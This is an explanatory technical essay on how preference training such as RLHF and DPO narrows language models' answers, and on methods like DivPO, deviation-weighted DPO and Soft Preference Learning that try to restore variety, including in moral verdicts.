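# Training objectives that reward varied answers, and whether they widen moral reasoning and stance

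## How preference training narrows a model's answers

A language model assigns a probability to every possible answer to a prompt and replies by sampling from those probabilities. Developers first train the model to predict text from the internet and other sources, then turn it into an assistant in a second phase called post-training. Post-training usually starts with example answers for the model to imitate and continues with preference training, which shifts probability towards answers that people, or AI models standing in for people, judged to be better. Preference training improves the answers but also makes them more alike, so someone who asks the same question sixteen times may get much the same reply in sixteen different wordings.

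Narrowing does little harm when a question has one right answer, as in arithmetic. It matters more when many answers are good, as with stories, or when people disagree about which answer is right, as with moral questions. Several research groups have therefore written training objectives that reward variety as well as quality, and have tested them mostly on personas, stories and mathematics. Few studies have measured whether the gains in variety extend to the moral verdicts a model gives and the reasons it offers for them.

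### From comparisons to a reward

The raw material is the preference pair: two answers to one prompt, one marked as chosen and the other as rejected. In the classic procedure, reinforcement learning from human feedback, developers use many such pairs to fit a reward model, a second model that takes a prompt x and an answer y and returns a single score, r(x,y). The Bradley–Terry formula connects scores to choices:

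P(y₁ preferred to y₂) = 1 / (1 + exp(−[r(x,y₁) − r(x,y₂)]))

The predicted probability that an annotator prefers one answer to another is the logistic function of the difference between their rewards. Equal rewards give a probability of 50%, a lead of one point gives 73%, and a lead of three points gives 95%. Adding ten points to every answer changes no prediction, because only the differences matter. Training adjusts the reward model to give high probability to the choices annotators made. If annotators split 60–40 between two answers, the reward gap is about 0.4, and later training on that reward can make the model give the preferred answer far more than 60% of the time.

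The developers then train the language model, now called the policy, against these scores. The policy produces answers, the reward model scores them, and each update makes high-scoring answers more likely. Korbak (2024), in *Aligning language models with human preferences*, shows that if reward is the only goal, the best possible policy puts all its probability on the top-scoring answer, or on several answers if they tie exactly. A perfect reward model would not prevent this, because the objective does not reward spreading probability across different answers.

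The usual remedy is a penalty for moving away from a reference model, which is a fixed copy of the model from before this step. The policy now maximizes

average reward − β · KL(π ‖ π_ref)

where π is the policy and π_ref the reference model. The KL divergence is the average, over the policy's own answers, of log[π(y|x) / π_ref(y|x)]. It is zero when the two distributions agree and grows as they part. The coefficient β sets the price of that movement. This objective has an exact solution:

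π*(y|x) = π_ref(y|x) · exp(r(x,y)/β) / Z(x)

Here π*(y|x) is the probability that the optimal policy gives answer y to prompt x, and π_ref(y|x) is that probability under the reference model. The factor exp(r(x,y)/β) grows with the reward, and grows faster when β is small. Z(x) is the sum of the numerator over all possible answers, so dividing by it makes the probabilities add up to one. Preference training, if carried out perfectly, therefore reweights answers that the reference model could already give.

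Rafailov and colleagues used this solution to drop the reward model and the reinforcement learning altogether. Their method, from *Direct Preference Optimization* (2023), goes by the initials DPO. The derivation, which *A Survey of Direct Preference Optimization* (2025) also sets out, begins by solving the equation above for the reward:

r(x,y) = β log[π*(y|x) / π_ref(y|x)] + β log Z(x)

Substituting this into the Bradley–Terry formula for a chosen and a rejected answer cancels Z(x), because both answers share a prompt. The predicted annotator choice then depends only on the policy and the reference model. Developers can therefore train the policy directly with an ordinary classification loss, which falls as the policy's ratio of chosen to rejected probability rises relative to the reference model's. DPO is derived from the same optimum, so in the ideal case it has the same tendency to narrow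 the model's answers.

### Three answers to one dilemma

Suppose a man asks whether to tell his sister that he has seen her husband's profile on a dating site, and there are only three possible answers: tell her now, speak to the husband first, or say nothing. The reference model gives these answers probabilities of 20%, 50% and 30%. The reward model scores them 1.0, 0.9 and 0.5, so the first two are almost tied. The exact solution depends on β as follows.

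| | Tell her now (reward 1.0) | Husband first (reward 0.9) | Say nothing (reward 0.5) | Effective number of answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reference model | 20% | 50% | 30% | 2.8 |
| β = 1 | 24.0% | 54.2% | 21.8% | 2.7 |
| β = 0.1 | 51.8% | 47.7% | 0.5% | 2.1 |
| β = 0.01 | 99.99% | 0.01% | practically 0% | 1.0 |

The last column is calculated from the entropy, H = −Σ p log p, which measures how evenly a distribution spreads its probability p across the answers. Entropy is zero when one answer has all the probability and highest when all answers are equally likely. Raising e to the power H converts it into an effective number of answers.

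The reason for the sharp drop is easiest to see in the ratio of two answers, which GX-Chen, Prakash and colleagues (2025), in *KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning is Designed to Mode Collapse*, use as their main tool. Z(x) cancels again:

π*(y₁|x) / π*(y₂|x) = [π_ref(y₁|x) / π_ref(y₂|x)] · exp([r(x,y₁) − r(x,y₂)] / β)

The reward gap is divided by β and then exponentiated. With β at 0.001, which GX-Chen and colleagues describe as common, a gap of 0.1 makes the higher-reward answer about 2.7 × 10⁴³ times as likely as one that was equally likely under the reference model. In the example, the first two answers are equally likely when β is about 0.11. At higher values of β, the answer with the higher probability under the reference model remains more likely, while at lower values a reward advantage of 0.1 is enough to make the other answer more likely.

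If the reward model scored the first two answers equally, the exponential would be 1 at every β, and their ratio would stay at two to five, as in the reference model. Lowering β to 0.01 would eliminate "say nothing" and leave 29% for telling the sister and 71% for approaching the husband. So a good answer that starts out rare stays rare next to an equally good common one, however weak the penalty. Equal scores are routine in mathematics, where a checking program gives every correct solution the same reward.

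Mode collapse is the concentration of probability on a few answers when others are as good or nearly as good. Researchers disagree about whether the KL penalty prevents it. Korbak credits the penalty with preserving the fluency and diversity of the original model. *Adversarial Training for Process Reward Models* (2025) offers a proof that the optimal policy cannot collapse if the reference model gives every answer some probability, because the optimal policy then does too. GX-Chen and colleagues start from the same formula and conclude that it can collapse. Most of this dispute seems to be about what "collapse" means. At β = 0.01, "say nothing" keeps a probability of about 3 in 10²², which is enough for the proof but so small that no user will ever see that answer. GX-Chen and colleagues ask whether all the high-reward answers have high probability, which is a better test of the variety users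 encounter.

Real training also falls short of the exact optimum, and two theoretical papers suggest that this narrows a model's answers further. *Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning* (2026) argues that when β is small, the network may be unable to represent the ideal target, and that optimization then drifts towards policies it can represent, which produce very few valid answers. The paper presents this as a qualitative prediction. *Measuring and Mitigating Solution Mode Collapse in RLVR* (2026) studies training with no KL or entropy term, where a program verifies the answers. In its simplified model, the correct answer that starts with the highest probability ends up with all the probability, although every correct answer earns the same reward. The ratio between equally good answers therefore lasts only while training includes a penalty that preserves it.

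### Words, content, verdicts and reasons

Answers to the man with the dating-site problem can vary in four ways at once. Lexical diversity is variety in wording, as with "tell her" and "she should hear it from you", which otherwise hardly differ. Semantic diversity is variety in content, as when one reply explains how to break the news and another explains how to check that the profile is not ten years old. Stance diversity is variety in the verdict, with some replies in favour of telling her and some against. Diversity of moral reasoning is variety in the considerations behind a verdict. For example, two replies may both favour telling her, one because she has a right to know and the other because she would lose trust in a brother who hid it. A set of replies can score high on lexical and semantic diversity even if every reply reaches the same verdict for the same reason.

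### Where variety disappears in Olmo 3

Post-training has several stages, and the theory above concerns only some of them. In *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?*, Karouzos, Tan and Aletras (2026) measured the loss of output diversity at each stage in Olmo 3, a family of open models whose developers released the training data and a copy of the model after each stage. They compared 13 such copies, all with about seven billion parameters and derived from the same base model.

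Two of the lines, Think and Instruct, go through the same three stages: supervised fine-tuning, which trains the model to imitate example answers, then DPO, then reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards and no KL penalty. The Think line is trained to write out its reasoning before answering. Its fine-tuning data are about 2.3 million reasoning traces from only two "teacher" models, QwQ-32B and DeepSeek-R1. The Instruct line, which answers directly, starts from the fine-tuned Think model and trains on about 2.2 million more examples from a wider set of sources. A third line, RL-Zero, applies reinforcement learning directly to the base model.

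The test material covered 15 tasks in summarization, code, reasoning, instruction following, story writing and what the paper calls value pluralism. Under that last heading come WildBench, a set of tasks from real users, and PRISM, which contains value-laden conversations on contested topics. For each prompt the researchers drew 16 answers, removed any written-out reasoning, and applied four measures:

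- a count of distinct word sequences, corrected for length (lexical);
- the average distance between the answers' embeddings, which are numerical representations of meaning (semantic);
- the Vendi Score, which uses the same embeddings to estimate the effective number of different answers, up to 16;
- a classifier's judgement of whether pairs of answers imply or contradict each other, where 0 means mutual agreement, 1 neutrality, and anything higher a surplus of contradictions.

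Averaged over the 15 tasks, semantic diversity changed as follows, in percentage points of the base model's level.

| Line | Supervised fine-tuning | DPO | Reinforcement learning | Share kept at the end |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Think | −62 | −4 | +4 | 38% |
| Instruct | −38 | −23 | −5 | 34% |
| RL-Zero | none | none | single stage | 93% |

On PRISM, the final Think and Instruct models both kept only 22% of the base model's semantic diversity, and the effective number of different answers fell from 4.6 to 1.6. The wording of the answers became more varied even as their content narrowed, with lexical diversity rising from 0.24 in the base model to 0.74 in Think and 0.70 in Instruct. Karouzos and colleagues report that diversity in Think collapsed most on value-laden tasks, but their detailed figures support this only in part. XSum, a set of news articles to summarize, lost slightly more diversity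 than PRISM did, while WildBench kept 52% and story prompts kept 37%.

Some of the lost variety consisted of weak answers. A base model often rambles or misses the question, and GPT-4.1-mini, acting as judge, preferred the final Think model's PRISM answers to the base model's in about 94% of comparisons. On six tasks with checkable answers, the researchers separated the loss of incorrect answers from real narrowing by measuring diversity among correct answers only. Real narrowing accounted for 83% of the drop on one instruction-following set, roughly 60% in mathematics, and under 10% on one of the coding sets. Answers to contested moral questions can't be checked this way, so it is unknown how much of the PRISM drop comes from losing weak answers.

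The contradiction scores come closest to measuring stance. On PRISM they were 1.09 for the base model, 1.04 for Think and 0.95 for Instruct. Karouzos and colleagues read the Instruct score as a sign that stances converged along with content. They leave open whether Think's contradictions reflect different stances or incoherence. The differences are small, and the classifier compares answers by pairing their sentences in order, which is a rough method for PRISM replies that average about 700 words.

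Karouzos and colleagues attribute the timing and steepness of the loss of variety to the training data. Think and Instruct follow the same three-stage recipe, but nearly all of Think's loss came while it was imitating two teachers, whereas Instruct lost much of its variety later, under DPO. The second round of fine-tuning restored a median 40% of what the Think model had lost before it, probably because the new data came from more sources. On this account, DPO had little effect in Think because the chosen and rejected answers were already nearly identical, which gave the training signal little to act on.

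The researchers attribute the level at which both lines end up to the training method, since the lines reached 38% and 34% by very different routes. They suspect that broader data can slow the decline but not raise the final level, which would require changing the objective itself. They also suppressed reasoning before answering in the Think models to test whether it was causing the loss of diversity. They report that diversity did not recover, and on PRISM the score rose only from 0.091 to 0.102. Summaries were an exception, with diversity more than doubling on one news set, though their win rate against reference summaries fell from 98% to 50%.

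This evidence is observational. Nobody retrained Olmo 3 with the data swapped and everything else held fixed, and the two main lines differ in more than the number of teachers. RL-Zero kept its variety, but it used different data and a different method, and it solved only 50–61% of a set of school mathematics problems at the first attempt, against 93% for Think and 80% for Instruct. Reinforcement learning reduced Instruct's diversity on those same problems by 37 points, roughly as the winner-take-all model in *Measuring and Mitigating Solution Mode Collapse in RLVR* predicts, but it slightly widened Think's answers on most tasks. Think had lost most of its variety before DPO began, so a fix at the preference stage may come too late.

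Researchers have tried four ways of training models to give more varied answers. Some build preference pairs in which the chosen answer both scores well and is rare. Others add an entropy term to the objective, which rewards the model for spreading probability over more answers. A third approach trains the model to sample answers in proportion to their reward instead of maximizing reward, so an answer with half the reward of another appears half as often. A fourth samples a group of answers to the same prompt and gives each one extra reward for differing from the rest.

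## Choosing rare, high-scoring answers as the preferred examples

The DPO loss compares two answers at a time, so developers can change what a model learns by changing how they pair answers. They usually sample several answers to a prompt, score them with a reward model, and pair the best with the worst. If the model already gives the best answer often, training on that pair makes that answer even more common. In *Diverse Preference Optimization*, Lanchantin, Chen and colleagues (2025) proposed pairing a rare good answer with a common bad one instead. Their method, DivPO, leaves the loss unchanged.

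### How DivPO builds a pair

For each training prompt the procedure runs as follows.

1. Sample a pool of answers from the model.
2. Score every answer with a reward model.
3. Form a high group and a low group. The quality threshold, written ρ, is a percentage of the distance between the lowest and highest scores in the pool. Answers within that distance of the top score enter the high group, and answers within it of the bottom score enter the low group. The rest drop out.
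4. Take the most diverse answer in the high group as the chosen answer, y_c.
5. Take the least diverse answer in the low group as the rejected answer, y_r.
6. Train on the pair with the ordinary DPO loss:

−log σ( β log[π(y_c|x) / π_ref(y_c|x)] − β log[π(y_r|x) / π_ref(y_r|x)] )

Here σ is the logistic function from the Bradley–Terry formula, and Lanchantin and colleagues set β to 0.1 throughout. In offline training they build all the pairs once, from the starting model, while in online training they build new pairs at every step from the current model.

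Lanchantin and colleagues test three definitions of "most diverse". The model-probability criterion scores an answer's diversity as −log π(y|x), so the answers the model is least likely to produce count as the most diverse. The word-frequency criterion favours answers whose words seldom appear elsewhere in the group. For the third criterion, they show the group to a larger language model and ask it to pick the most and least unique answers.

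Suppose the model produces six replies to the case of the man who has seen his brother-in-law on a dating site. The numbers are invented. The third column gives each reply's average log-probability per token (a word or part of a word), and lower values mean rarer text.

| Reply | Reward | Average log-probability | Group at ρ = 30% |
|---|---|---|---|
| A: speak to the husband first | 0.160 | −0.9 | high |
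| B: speak to the husband first, reworded | 0.158 | −1.0 | high |
| C: tell her now | 0.150 | −2.1 | high |
| D: say nothing | 0.130 | −2.3 | neither |
| E: a vague reply with no advice | 0.110 | −0.8 | low |
| F: a rambling reply | 0.100 | −2.0 | low |

The rewards span 0.060, and 30% of that is 0.018, so the high group starts at 0.142 and the low group ends at 0.118. Ordinary DPO pairs A with F, which favours the most common good advice over a reply the model rarely gives anyway. DivPO pairs C with E, so the model learns to give a rare good answer more often and a common poor answer less often. The chosen reply's reward is 0.010 lower than under ordinary DPO.

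ρ controls how much quality the developer will give up for rarity. Setting it to zero gives the same pair as DPO. At 50%, the two groups meet at 0.130 and D falls in both. The chosen reply then becomes D, which is rarer than C but scores lower.

The threshold depends on the range of rewards in the pool, so one very bad answer can lower it. Adding a seventh reply with a reward of zero widens the range to 0.160. The high group at ρ = 30% then reaches down to 0.112, which lets D in, and D becomes the chosen reply although nothing about it has changed. ρ is a share of the reward range, not of the answers. A developer who instead took the top third of the original six answers would have only A and B to choose from, and would pick B, which rewords the most common advice.

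Jinnai and Honda (2024), in *Annotation-Efficient Preference Optimization for Language Model Alignment*, had already selected varied pairs, but to reduce the human labelling needed. From as many as 128 sampled answers they kept two, using a score that adds each answer's average similarity to the whole pool (a proxy for quality) to the distance between the two answers kept. An annotator (a reward model in the experiments) then marked the better one as chosen. On AlpacaFarm, a set of general instructions, the trained model beat its starting point in about 60% of comparisons, against 57% when the two answers came from random sampling at the same settings. Labelling all 128 answers raised this to 67% but took 64 times as many labels. The procedure does not favour the rarer answer. It varies the pairs so that the model learns more from each label, whereas DivPO marks the rare answer as chosen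 so that the model will produce it more often.

### Names, cities and occupations

In the first DivPO experiment, Lanchantin and colleagues used a single prompt, which asked Meta's open model Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct to invent a person and give a first name, city of birth and occupation in JSON, a structured text format. They drew 10,000 outputs from each model. For each attribute, they divided the number of different values by the number of outputs in valid format.

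| Model | First name | City | Occupation | Average | Valid format |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 30.45% | 13.82% | 27.93% | 24.07% | 45.51% |
| Online DPO | 11.61% | 3.19% | 10.82% | 8.54% | 99.99% |
| Offline DivPO, word frequency | 49.68% | 27.87% | 57.47% | 45.01% | 98.73% |
| Online DivPO, word frequency | 52.04% | 45.35% | 65.03% | 54.14% | 99.80% |
| Online DivPO, model probability | 53.85% | 29.21% | 55.77% | 46.28% | 98.26% |

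The paper's headline claim of "45.6% more diverse persona attributes" is a difference in percentage points. The share of different values was 54.14% with online DivPO and 8.54% with online DPO, which makes it more than six times as high with DivPO. The common values also became less dominant. The starting model had named more than one person in ten Astrid, while DivPO spread its outputs more evenly over the most frequent names.

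The starting model's 24.07% is harder to interpret because fewer than half of its outputs were valid, and the share of different values tends to fall as a sample grows. Counts are a fairer comparison. The starting model produced roughly 1,400 different first names in 4,550 valid outputs, while online DivPO with word frequency produced about 5,200 in 9,980, so the gain is larger than the percentages suggest.

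However, this experiment provides little evidence about the quality threshold, because every valid output earned a reward of 1. Lanchantin and colleagues therefore put all valid outputs into both groups and chose pairs by the diversity criterion alone. They also added some pairs of valid and invalid outputs to keep the format intact. The DPO baseline trained only on these valid-invalid pairs, so nothing in its training encouraged variety. Training and testing also used the same prompt, and the diversity criterion rewarded much the same thing that the researchers then counted. The result is good evidence that pair selection can spread probability over a set of equally acceptable values, but weaker evidence about open questions, where quality varies and differences are harder to count.

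### Word lists and stories

The threshold did matter in the second experiment, where the model had to list five words that could appear in a story with a given title. Llama-3.1-405B-Instruct, a much larger model, wrote 5,000 titles for training and 1,000 for testing. The researchers sampled 100 lists for each training title and scored them with ArmoRM, a publicly available reward model. At test time they sampled 16 lists per title and counted the different words, up to a possible 80. The DivPO rows below use the model-probability criterion.

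| Model | Different words in 16 lists | Average reward | Wins against starting model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 47.8 | 0.1178 | n/a |
| DPO | 31.1 | 0.1759 | 83.5% |
| DivPO, ρ = 1% | 26.2 | 0.1752 | 87.9% |
| DivPO, ρ = 10% | 34.3 | 0.1716 | 84.1% |
| DivPO, ρ = 20% | 44.4 | 0.1645 | 75.9% |
| DivPO, ρ = 30% | 54.3 | 0.1645 | 67.7% |
| DivPO, ρ = 40% | 64.6 | 0.1579 | 53.7% |
| DivPO, ρ = 50% | 72.1 | 0.1446 | 39.7% |

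As ρ increases, variety rises steadily and quality falls. The other headline figure, a 74.6% increase in "story diversity", compares the 54.3 different words at ρ = 30% with DPO's 31.1. This one is a relative increase, but it measures variety in lists of five words, not in stories. Lanchantin and colleagues say DivPO's win rates are similar to those of standard baselines. That is true at ρ = 10%, where variety is only a tenth higher than DPO's, but at ρ = 30% the win rate is 16 points lower.

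DivPO looks better against the starting model on average reward than in direct comparisons. At ρ = 50%, its average reward is well above the starting model's, but it wins only 39.7% of the direct comparisons. This is probably because the researchers gave a reward of zero to any list without exactly five words, which would lower the average of a model that often miscounts. Still, when they varied the starting model's sampling temperature or DPO's β, they found no setting that gave more variety than DivPO at the same average reward.

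For one test title, "The Eyes of the World", DPO's 16 lists contained 31 different words, and "witness" appeared in 11 of the lists. DivPO's lists contained 58 different words, and the most frequent, "omniscient", appeared in five. The average reward was the same for both methods.

To produce full stories, the researchers gave each word list to the original Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, which had no DivPO training, and asked it for a one-paragraph story that used the words. Sixteen stories on one title contained about 708 different words when the lists came from the model trained with DPO, 766 when they came from the starting model, and 814 when they came from the model trained with DivPO at ρ = 30%. DivPO's increase over DPO was 15%, compared with 74.6% for the lists themselves. Average reward was 0.1638 for DPO and 0.1600 for DivPO. At ρ = 50%, DivPO's word count rose to 921 and its reward fell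 to 0.1528.

### Weighting pairs by how unusual the chosen story is

DivPO uses only a small part of what the developers sample: in the word-list experiment it kept two answers out of every hundred. Chung, Padmakumar and colleagues (2025), in *Modifying Large Language Model Post-Training for Diverse Creative Writing*, kept all their pairs and gave more weight to those in which the chosen story was unusual. Their version of DPO multiplies each pair's loss by a number, δ_w:

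−δ_w · log σ( β log[π(y_w|x) / π_ref(y_w|x)] − β log[π(y_l|x) / π_ref(y_l|x)] )

Here y_w is the chosen story and y_l the rejected one. The weight depends on the chosen story's deviation, which is the average distance between its embedding and those of all other stories for the same prompt. Chung and colleagues rescale the deviations so that the most typical story gets zero and the weights average one. Suppose four stories have deviations of 0.20, 0.25, 0.30 and 0.45. Subtracting the smallest and dividing by the range gives 0, 0.2, 0.4 and 1. Multiplying these by 2.5 makes them average one, so the final weights are 0, 0.5, 1 and 2.5. The model therefore learns most from pairs where the most unusual story was chosen and nothing from pairs where the most typical one was.

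They did the same with odds ratio preference optimization (ORPO), which needs no reference model. ORPO combines ordinary imitation of the chosen answer with a term that raises its odds relative to the rejected answer. The deviation weight multiplies both parts.

For training, Chung and colleagues used 421,330 human-written responses to 95,805 prompts on r/WritingPrompts, a forum where users write stories based on ideas that others post. They used the number of upvotes as a rough measure of quality. The unusual examples therefore came from many different writers, whereas DivPO can only promote answers that the model already produces.

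The researchers trained Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B, measured deviation by content, style or both, and sampled four stories for each of 1,000 test prompts. Weighting by content or style made the stories more varied in that respect, usually with little loss of predicted upvotes. The best model was a Llama trained with both weightings. Its stories were nearly as varied in content as the human ones and slightly less varied in style, and its predicted quality was close to GPT-4o's. The quality scores are approximate, since the model that predicts upvotes had a rank correlation of only 0.51 with actual upvotes. The variety scores are also limited because the researchers used the same embedding models to weight the training data and evaluate the results.

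A human comparison provides some independent evidence. Five of the researchers compared sets of four story summaries for 50 prompts, without knowing which model had written each set. They judged the new model's set more varied than GPT-4o's every time. They found it more varied than ordinary DPO's in 62% of cases and less varied in 26%. Agreement between evaluators on the DPO comparison was poor, at 0.12 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement, so the advantage over DPO was hard to see in any one pair of sets.

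The examples help explain why GPT-4o was easy to beat. For the prompt "Why are you shaking, my love? You are king now", all four of its stories were about a new ruler or manager who doubts himself, and in three of them a partner reassures him. The new model wrote about a president who cannot bring himself to take a life, a couple sheltering from a storm, a child who meets spirits while diving, and a young bear prince facing an arranged marriage. These plots are different, but the diving story seems to have strayed from the prompt, and straying would also raise the score on a measure of distance between stories.

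Chung and colleagues also compared their method with DivPO on the same forum data. Deviation weighting gave more variety, but DivPO often scored slightly higher on predicted quality. When the training set held at most four stories per prompt, quality dropped under deviation weighting, probably because too many pairs had a weight of zero. Setting a minimum weight of 0.1 fixed this but lost some of the extra variety. However, they had modified DivPO to draw on a fixed set of human stories, take the top and bottom quarters of the stories instead of a share of the reward range, and relax the quality filter when a prompt had few stories. With four stories, it kept all four.

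### When the rare answer is just shorter

An answer can be statistically unusual for uninteresting reasons, such as its length. In *Diverse, not Short*, Deshpande, Ghose and colleagues (2025) asked models for five-sentence stories containing three given words, then built training pairs from the stories with their own implementation of DivPO. The chosen stories were on average 49.9 words shorter than the rejected ones. Entropy, their measure of diversity, and ArmoRM quality scores both tended to fall as stories got longer, so selecting for either favoured shorter stories. A model trained on such pairs learned to write shorter stories.

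The direction of the length bias depends on the criterion. A total log-probability falls with every token added, so choosing rare answers by it would tend to favour long ones. Lanchantin and colleagues averaged over length in the persona experiment. They used the total for the word lists, where the five-word limit mostly prevented the problem, but replies to a moral question have no such limit.

The remedy in *Diverse, not Short* is to match lengths. The model writes a story, and a second prompt then asks for a completely different one with the same number of words. The pair enters the training set, with the second story as chosen, only if that story

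- scores at least as high as the median first story,
- scores higher than the story it replaces,
- has higher entropy than that story, and
- differs from it in length by no more than five words.

From 200,000 pairs per model, Deshpande and colleagues kept the 3,000 with the largest gain in entropy and trained on them with DPO.

They then tested the models on new prompts. For creative writing, they scored how far apart in meaning the words of a story are. With Llama-3.1-8B, this score averaged 0.8515 for the starting model, 0.8521 for their DivPO and 0.8581 for the length-matched method. These differences are small, but so is the overall spread, with 90% of all stories scoring between 0.84 and 0.87. The length-matched method's improvement over both alternatives was statistically significant. Four people, two of whom had worked on the study, compared single stories and preferred the length-matched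 method to DivPO on diversity in 52% to 73% of cases. Llama's average quality score fell from 0.1451 to 0.1405, while Olmo-2-7B's rose slightly.

Both of these tests measure variety within one story, so a model that wrote the same wide-ranging story every time would do well on them. The persona task is more informative because it counts different values across 100 outputs. The length-matched Llama gave 69% different first names, compared with 65% for the starting model and 61% for DivPO, and the gains for cities and occupations were somewhat larger. None of these models had trained on personas, so some of the extra variety carried over to a new task. DivPO showed no such carry-over, but this is weaker evidence because Deshpande and colleagues replaced its original threshold and criterion with quartiles of answers and an entropy score.

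The trained models began to write longer stories even though the training data was matched for length, and the semantic score tends to rise with length. Deshpande and colleagues therefore also ranked each story's vocabulary against earlier stories of the same length, and most of those measures still improved. A version of their filter that took less computation, because it replaced entropy and reward scores with simple vocabulary formulas, did almost as well. Those formulas correlated only weakly with the scores they replaced (about 0.2 in each case), which suggests that much of the improvement came from requesting a completely different story.

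### Rarity and meaningful difference

A reply can have a low probability for many reasons. It may make a point the model usually misses, but it may also have an unusual length, use obscure words or contain a mistake. In the example above, DivPO chose C, which happened to give different advice. If C had repeated the advice to speak to the husband first, in words the model rarely uses, its log-probability could have been the same and DivPO would still have chosen it.

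The published samples give some reason to worry about this. For the title "The City of Lost Sounds", the stories built on DivPO's lists contain more distinct words than those built on DPO's (802 against 675). But the four stories printed from each set have much the same content, with a city, its half-heard melodies, and whispers in the streets. DivPO's stories add murmurations, meridians, "Echter harmonies" and a creature called the "Chimarera". The title explains some of the similarity, but the vocabulary clearly varies more than the plot.

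Wording and content can also move in opposite directions, as they did in Olmo 3, and different measures of content can give conflicting results. On story prompts, Karouzos and colleagues found that stories from the final Think and Instruct models had moved closer together in embedding space, but their contradiction scores stayed above 1 (1.12 and 1.02). The researchers take this to mean that the stories remained logically distinct. A developer who selected pairs by one of these measures could not assume that the other would improve.

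*Rethinking Post-training Diversity Collapse*, a paper from the 2026 International Conference on Machine Learning, argues that earlier successes in preserving diversity rest on surface-level measures, including embeddings as well as word counts. The paper tracks the emotional arc of stories and the type of opening they use, and reports that both still collapse in a model trained with diversity-preserving techniques. Its preliminary diagnosis is that the preference signal implicitly favours certain patterns, which training then exploits and amplifies. If that is right, choosing rare answers from the high-scoring group has limited benefit, because the stories in that group already share the patterns that the reward model scores highly.

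Lanchantin and colleagues answer the general worry by noting that their algorithm accepts any diversity criterion, so anyone who finds probability too crude can substitute a better one. The algorithm does allow this, and deviation weighting shows that embeddings can do a similar job, but their own results suggest that the choice of criterion makes a large difference. At ρ = 30%, the word lists contained 54.3 different words when they chose the pairs by model probability, 43.7 when they used word frequency, and 42.3 when they used a model as judge. The last two are below the starting model's 47.8. The judge was also not much of an alternative to counting words, since it was instructed to consider "unique words, word rarity, phrase structure".

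The substitution also requires the developer to supply a criterion that detects the differences that matter, which is the hard part. This is easy for personas, because two cities are either the same or different. But measures designed for personas or stories probably don't register a change of position on a moral question. For those questions, the developer would need a criterion that identifies the verdict in each reply, or the reasons given for it, and selects the rarest among the high-scoring replies. Such a criterion would distinguish "tell her now" from a florid version of "speak to the husband first". Lanchantin and colleagues did not test one.

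## Entropy terms in the training objective

An entropy term rewards the policy for spreading probability over more answers, however those answers differ, so unlike DivPO it needs no criterion for which answers count as different. But ten rewordings of one piece of advice can raise entropy as much as ten different pieces of advice.

### Two terms inside the KL penalty

The standard objective already contains an entropy term, because the KL penalty is the difference between two quantities:

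KL(π ‖ π_ref) = H(π, π_ref) − H(π)

H(π) is the policy's entropy. H(π, π_ref) is the cross-entropy, the average of −log π_ref(y|x) over the policy's answers, and it is high when the policy often gives answers that are improbable under the reference model. Subtracting β times the KL penalty therefore adds an entropy bonus, β·H(π), and pulls the policy towards the reference model through −β·H(π, π_ref). A developer who raises β to get more variety also strengthens the pull towards the reference model.

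Slocum, Parker-Sartori and Hadfield-Menell (2025), in *Diverse Preference Learning for Capabilities and Alignment*, gave the two terms separate weights. Their method, Soft Preference Learning (SPL), maximizes

average reward + α·H(π) − β·H(π, π_ref)

When α equals β, this is the standard objective. The exact solution is

π*(y|x) = π_ref(y|x)^(β/α) · exp(r(x,y)/α) / Z(x)

The substitution that produced the DPO loss works here too, and gives a loss for preference pairs:

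−log σ( α log[π(y_c|x) / π(y_r|x)] − β log[π_ref(y_c|x) / π_ref(y_r|x)] )

The only change from DPO is that α multiplies the policy's own log-ratio. With a larger α, a smaller gap between the probabilities of the chosen and rejected answers gives the same loss, so training tends to widen the gap less.

The case of the man and the dating site shows why separate weights help. The rewards and the reference model are the same as before.

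| | Tell her now (reward 1.0) | Husband first (reward 0.9) | Say nothing (reward 0.5) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reference model | 20% | 50% | 30% |
| α = β = 0.1 (ordinary DPO) | 51.8% | 47.7% | 0.5% |
| α = β = 0.2 | 37.9% | 57.4% | 4.7% |
| α = 0.2, β = 0.1 | 48.6% | 46.6% | 4.9% |
| α = 1, β = 0.1 | 38.1% | 37.8% | 24.1% |

Doubling both weights brings "say nothing" back to 4.7%, but it also makes the reference model's most common answer the most likely one again. Doubling α alone gives "say nothing" about the same share but keeps the three answers in the order that ordinary DPO gave them. A larger α also helps good answers that start out rare. If the first two answers had equal rewards, DPO would leave their ratio at two to five. Setting α at twice β would change it to the square root of that, or roughly three to five.

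### A population that splits 80 to 20

Slocum and colleagues use the same formula to ask what happens when annotators disagree. Suppose that 80% of them prefer one answer and 20% prefer the other. A reward model that fits these choices exactly makes exp(r) four times as large for the majority's answer. If p is the share of annotators who prefer answer y, the optimal policy is

π(y) ∝ π_ref(y)^(β/α) · p^(1/α)

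where ∝ means "proportional to". If the reference model is neutral, giving each answer 50%, the first factor is the same for both and drops out. The odds in favour of the majority's answer are then 4 to the power 1/α.

| α | Odds for the majority's answer | Share of the minority's answer |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 (ordinary DPO with β = 0.1) | about 1,000,000 to 1 | 0.0001% |
| 0.2 | 1,024 to 1 | 0.1% |
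| 0.5 | 16 to 1 | 5.9% |
| 1 | 4 to 1 | 20% |

Developers usually set β between 0.01 and 0.1, so ordinary preference training raises the annotators' odds to a power between 10 and 100. At α = 1, the policy gives each answer as often as annotators prefer it, which Slocum and colleagues call proportional representation. The match is exact only when the reference model is neutral. With β at 0.1, a reference model that favours the majority's answer nine to one would lower the minority's share from 20% to about 17%.

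With more than two answers, the result also assumes the Plackett–Luce model, in which the share of people who like an answer best is proportional to exp(r). No single set of rewards can represent a group in which most people prefer A to B, most prefer B to C, and most prefer C to A.

Slocum and colleagues recommend setting α between β and 1, although α = 1 gives the result they want in theory, because answer quality falls as α rises and some disagreement in preference data is noise. In HH-RLHF, the preference dataset they used for their chat experiments, raters disagree 37% of the time, and much of this is thought to be random error. If a fifth of annotators choose a bad answer by mistake, a policy trained at α = 1 gives it a fifth of the time. A smaller α removes such mistakes much as a majority vote would. For moral questions, a developer would want to remove the mistakes and keep the real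 disagreements, but adjusting α cannot separate the two.

### Whole answers and single tokens

Users and developers can already get more varied answers by raising the sampling temperature. The sampler raises the probability of each possible next token to the power 1/t, where t is the temperature, and rescales the results to add up to one. At t = 1 the probabilities stay the same, and at higher values unlikely tokens become more common.

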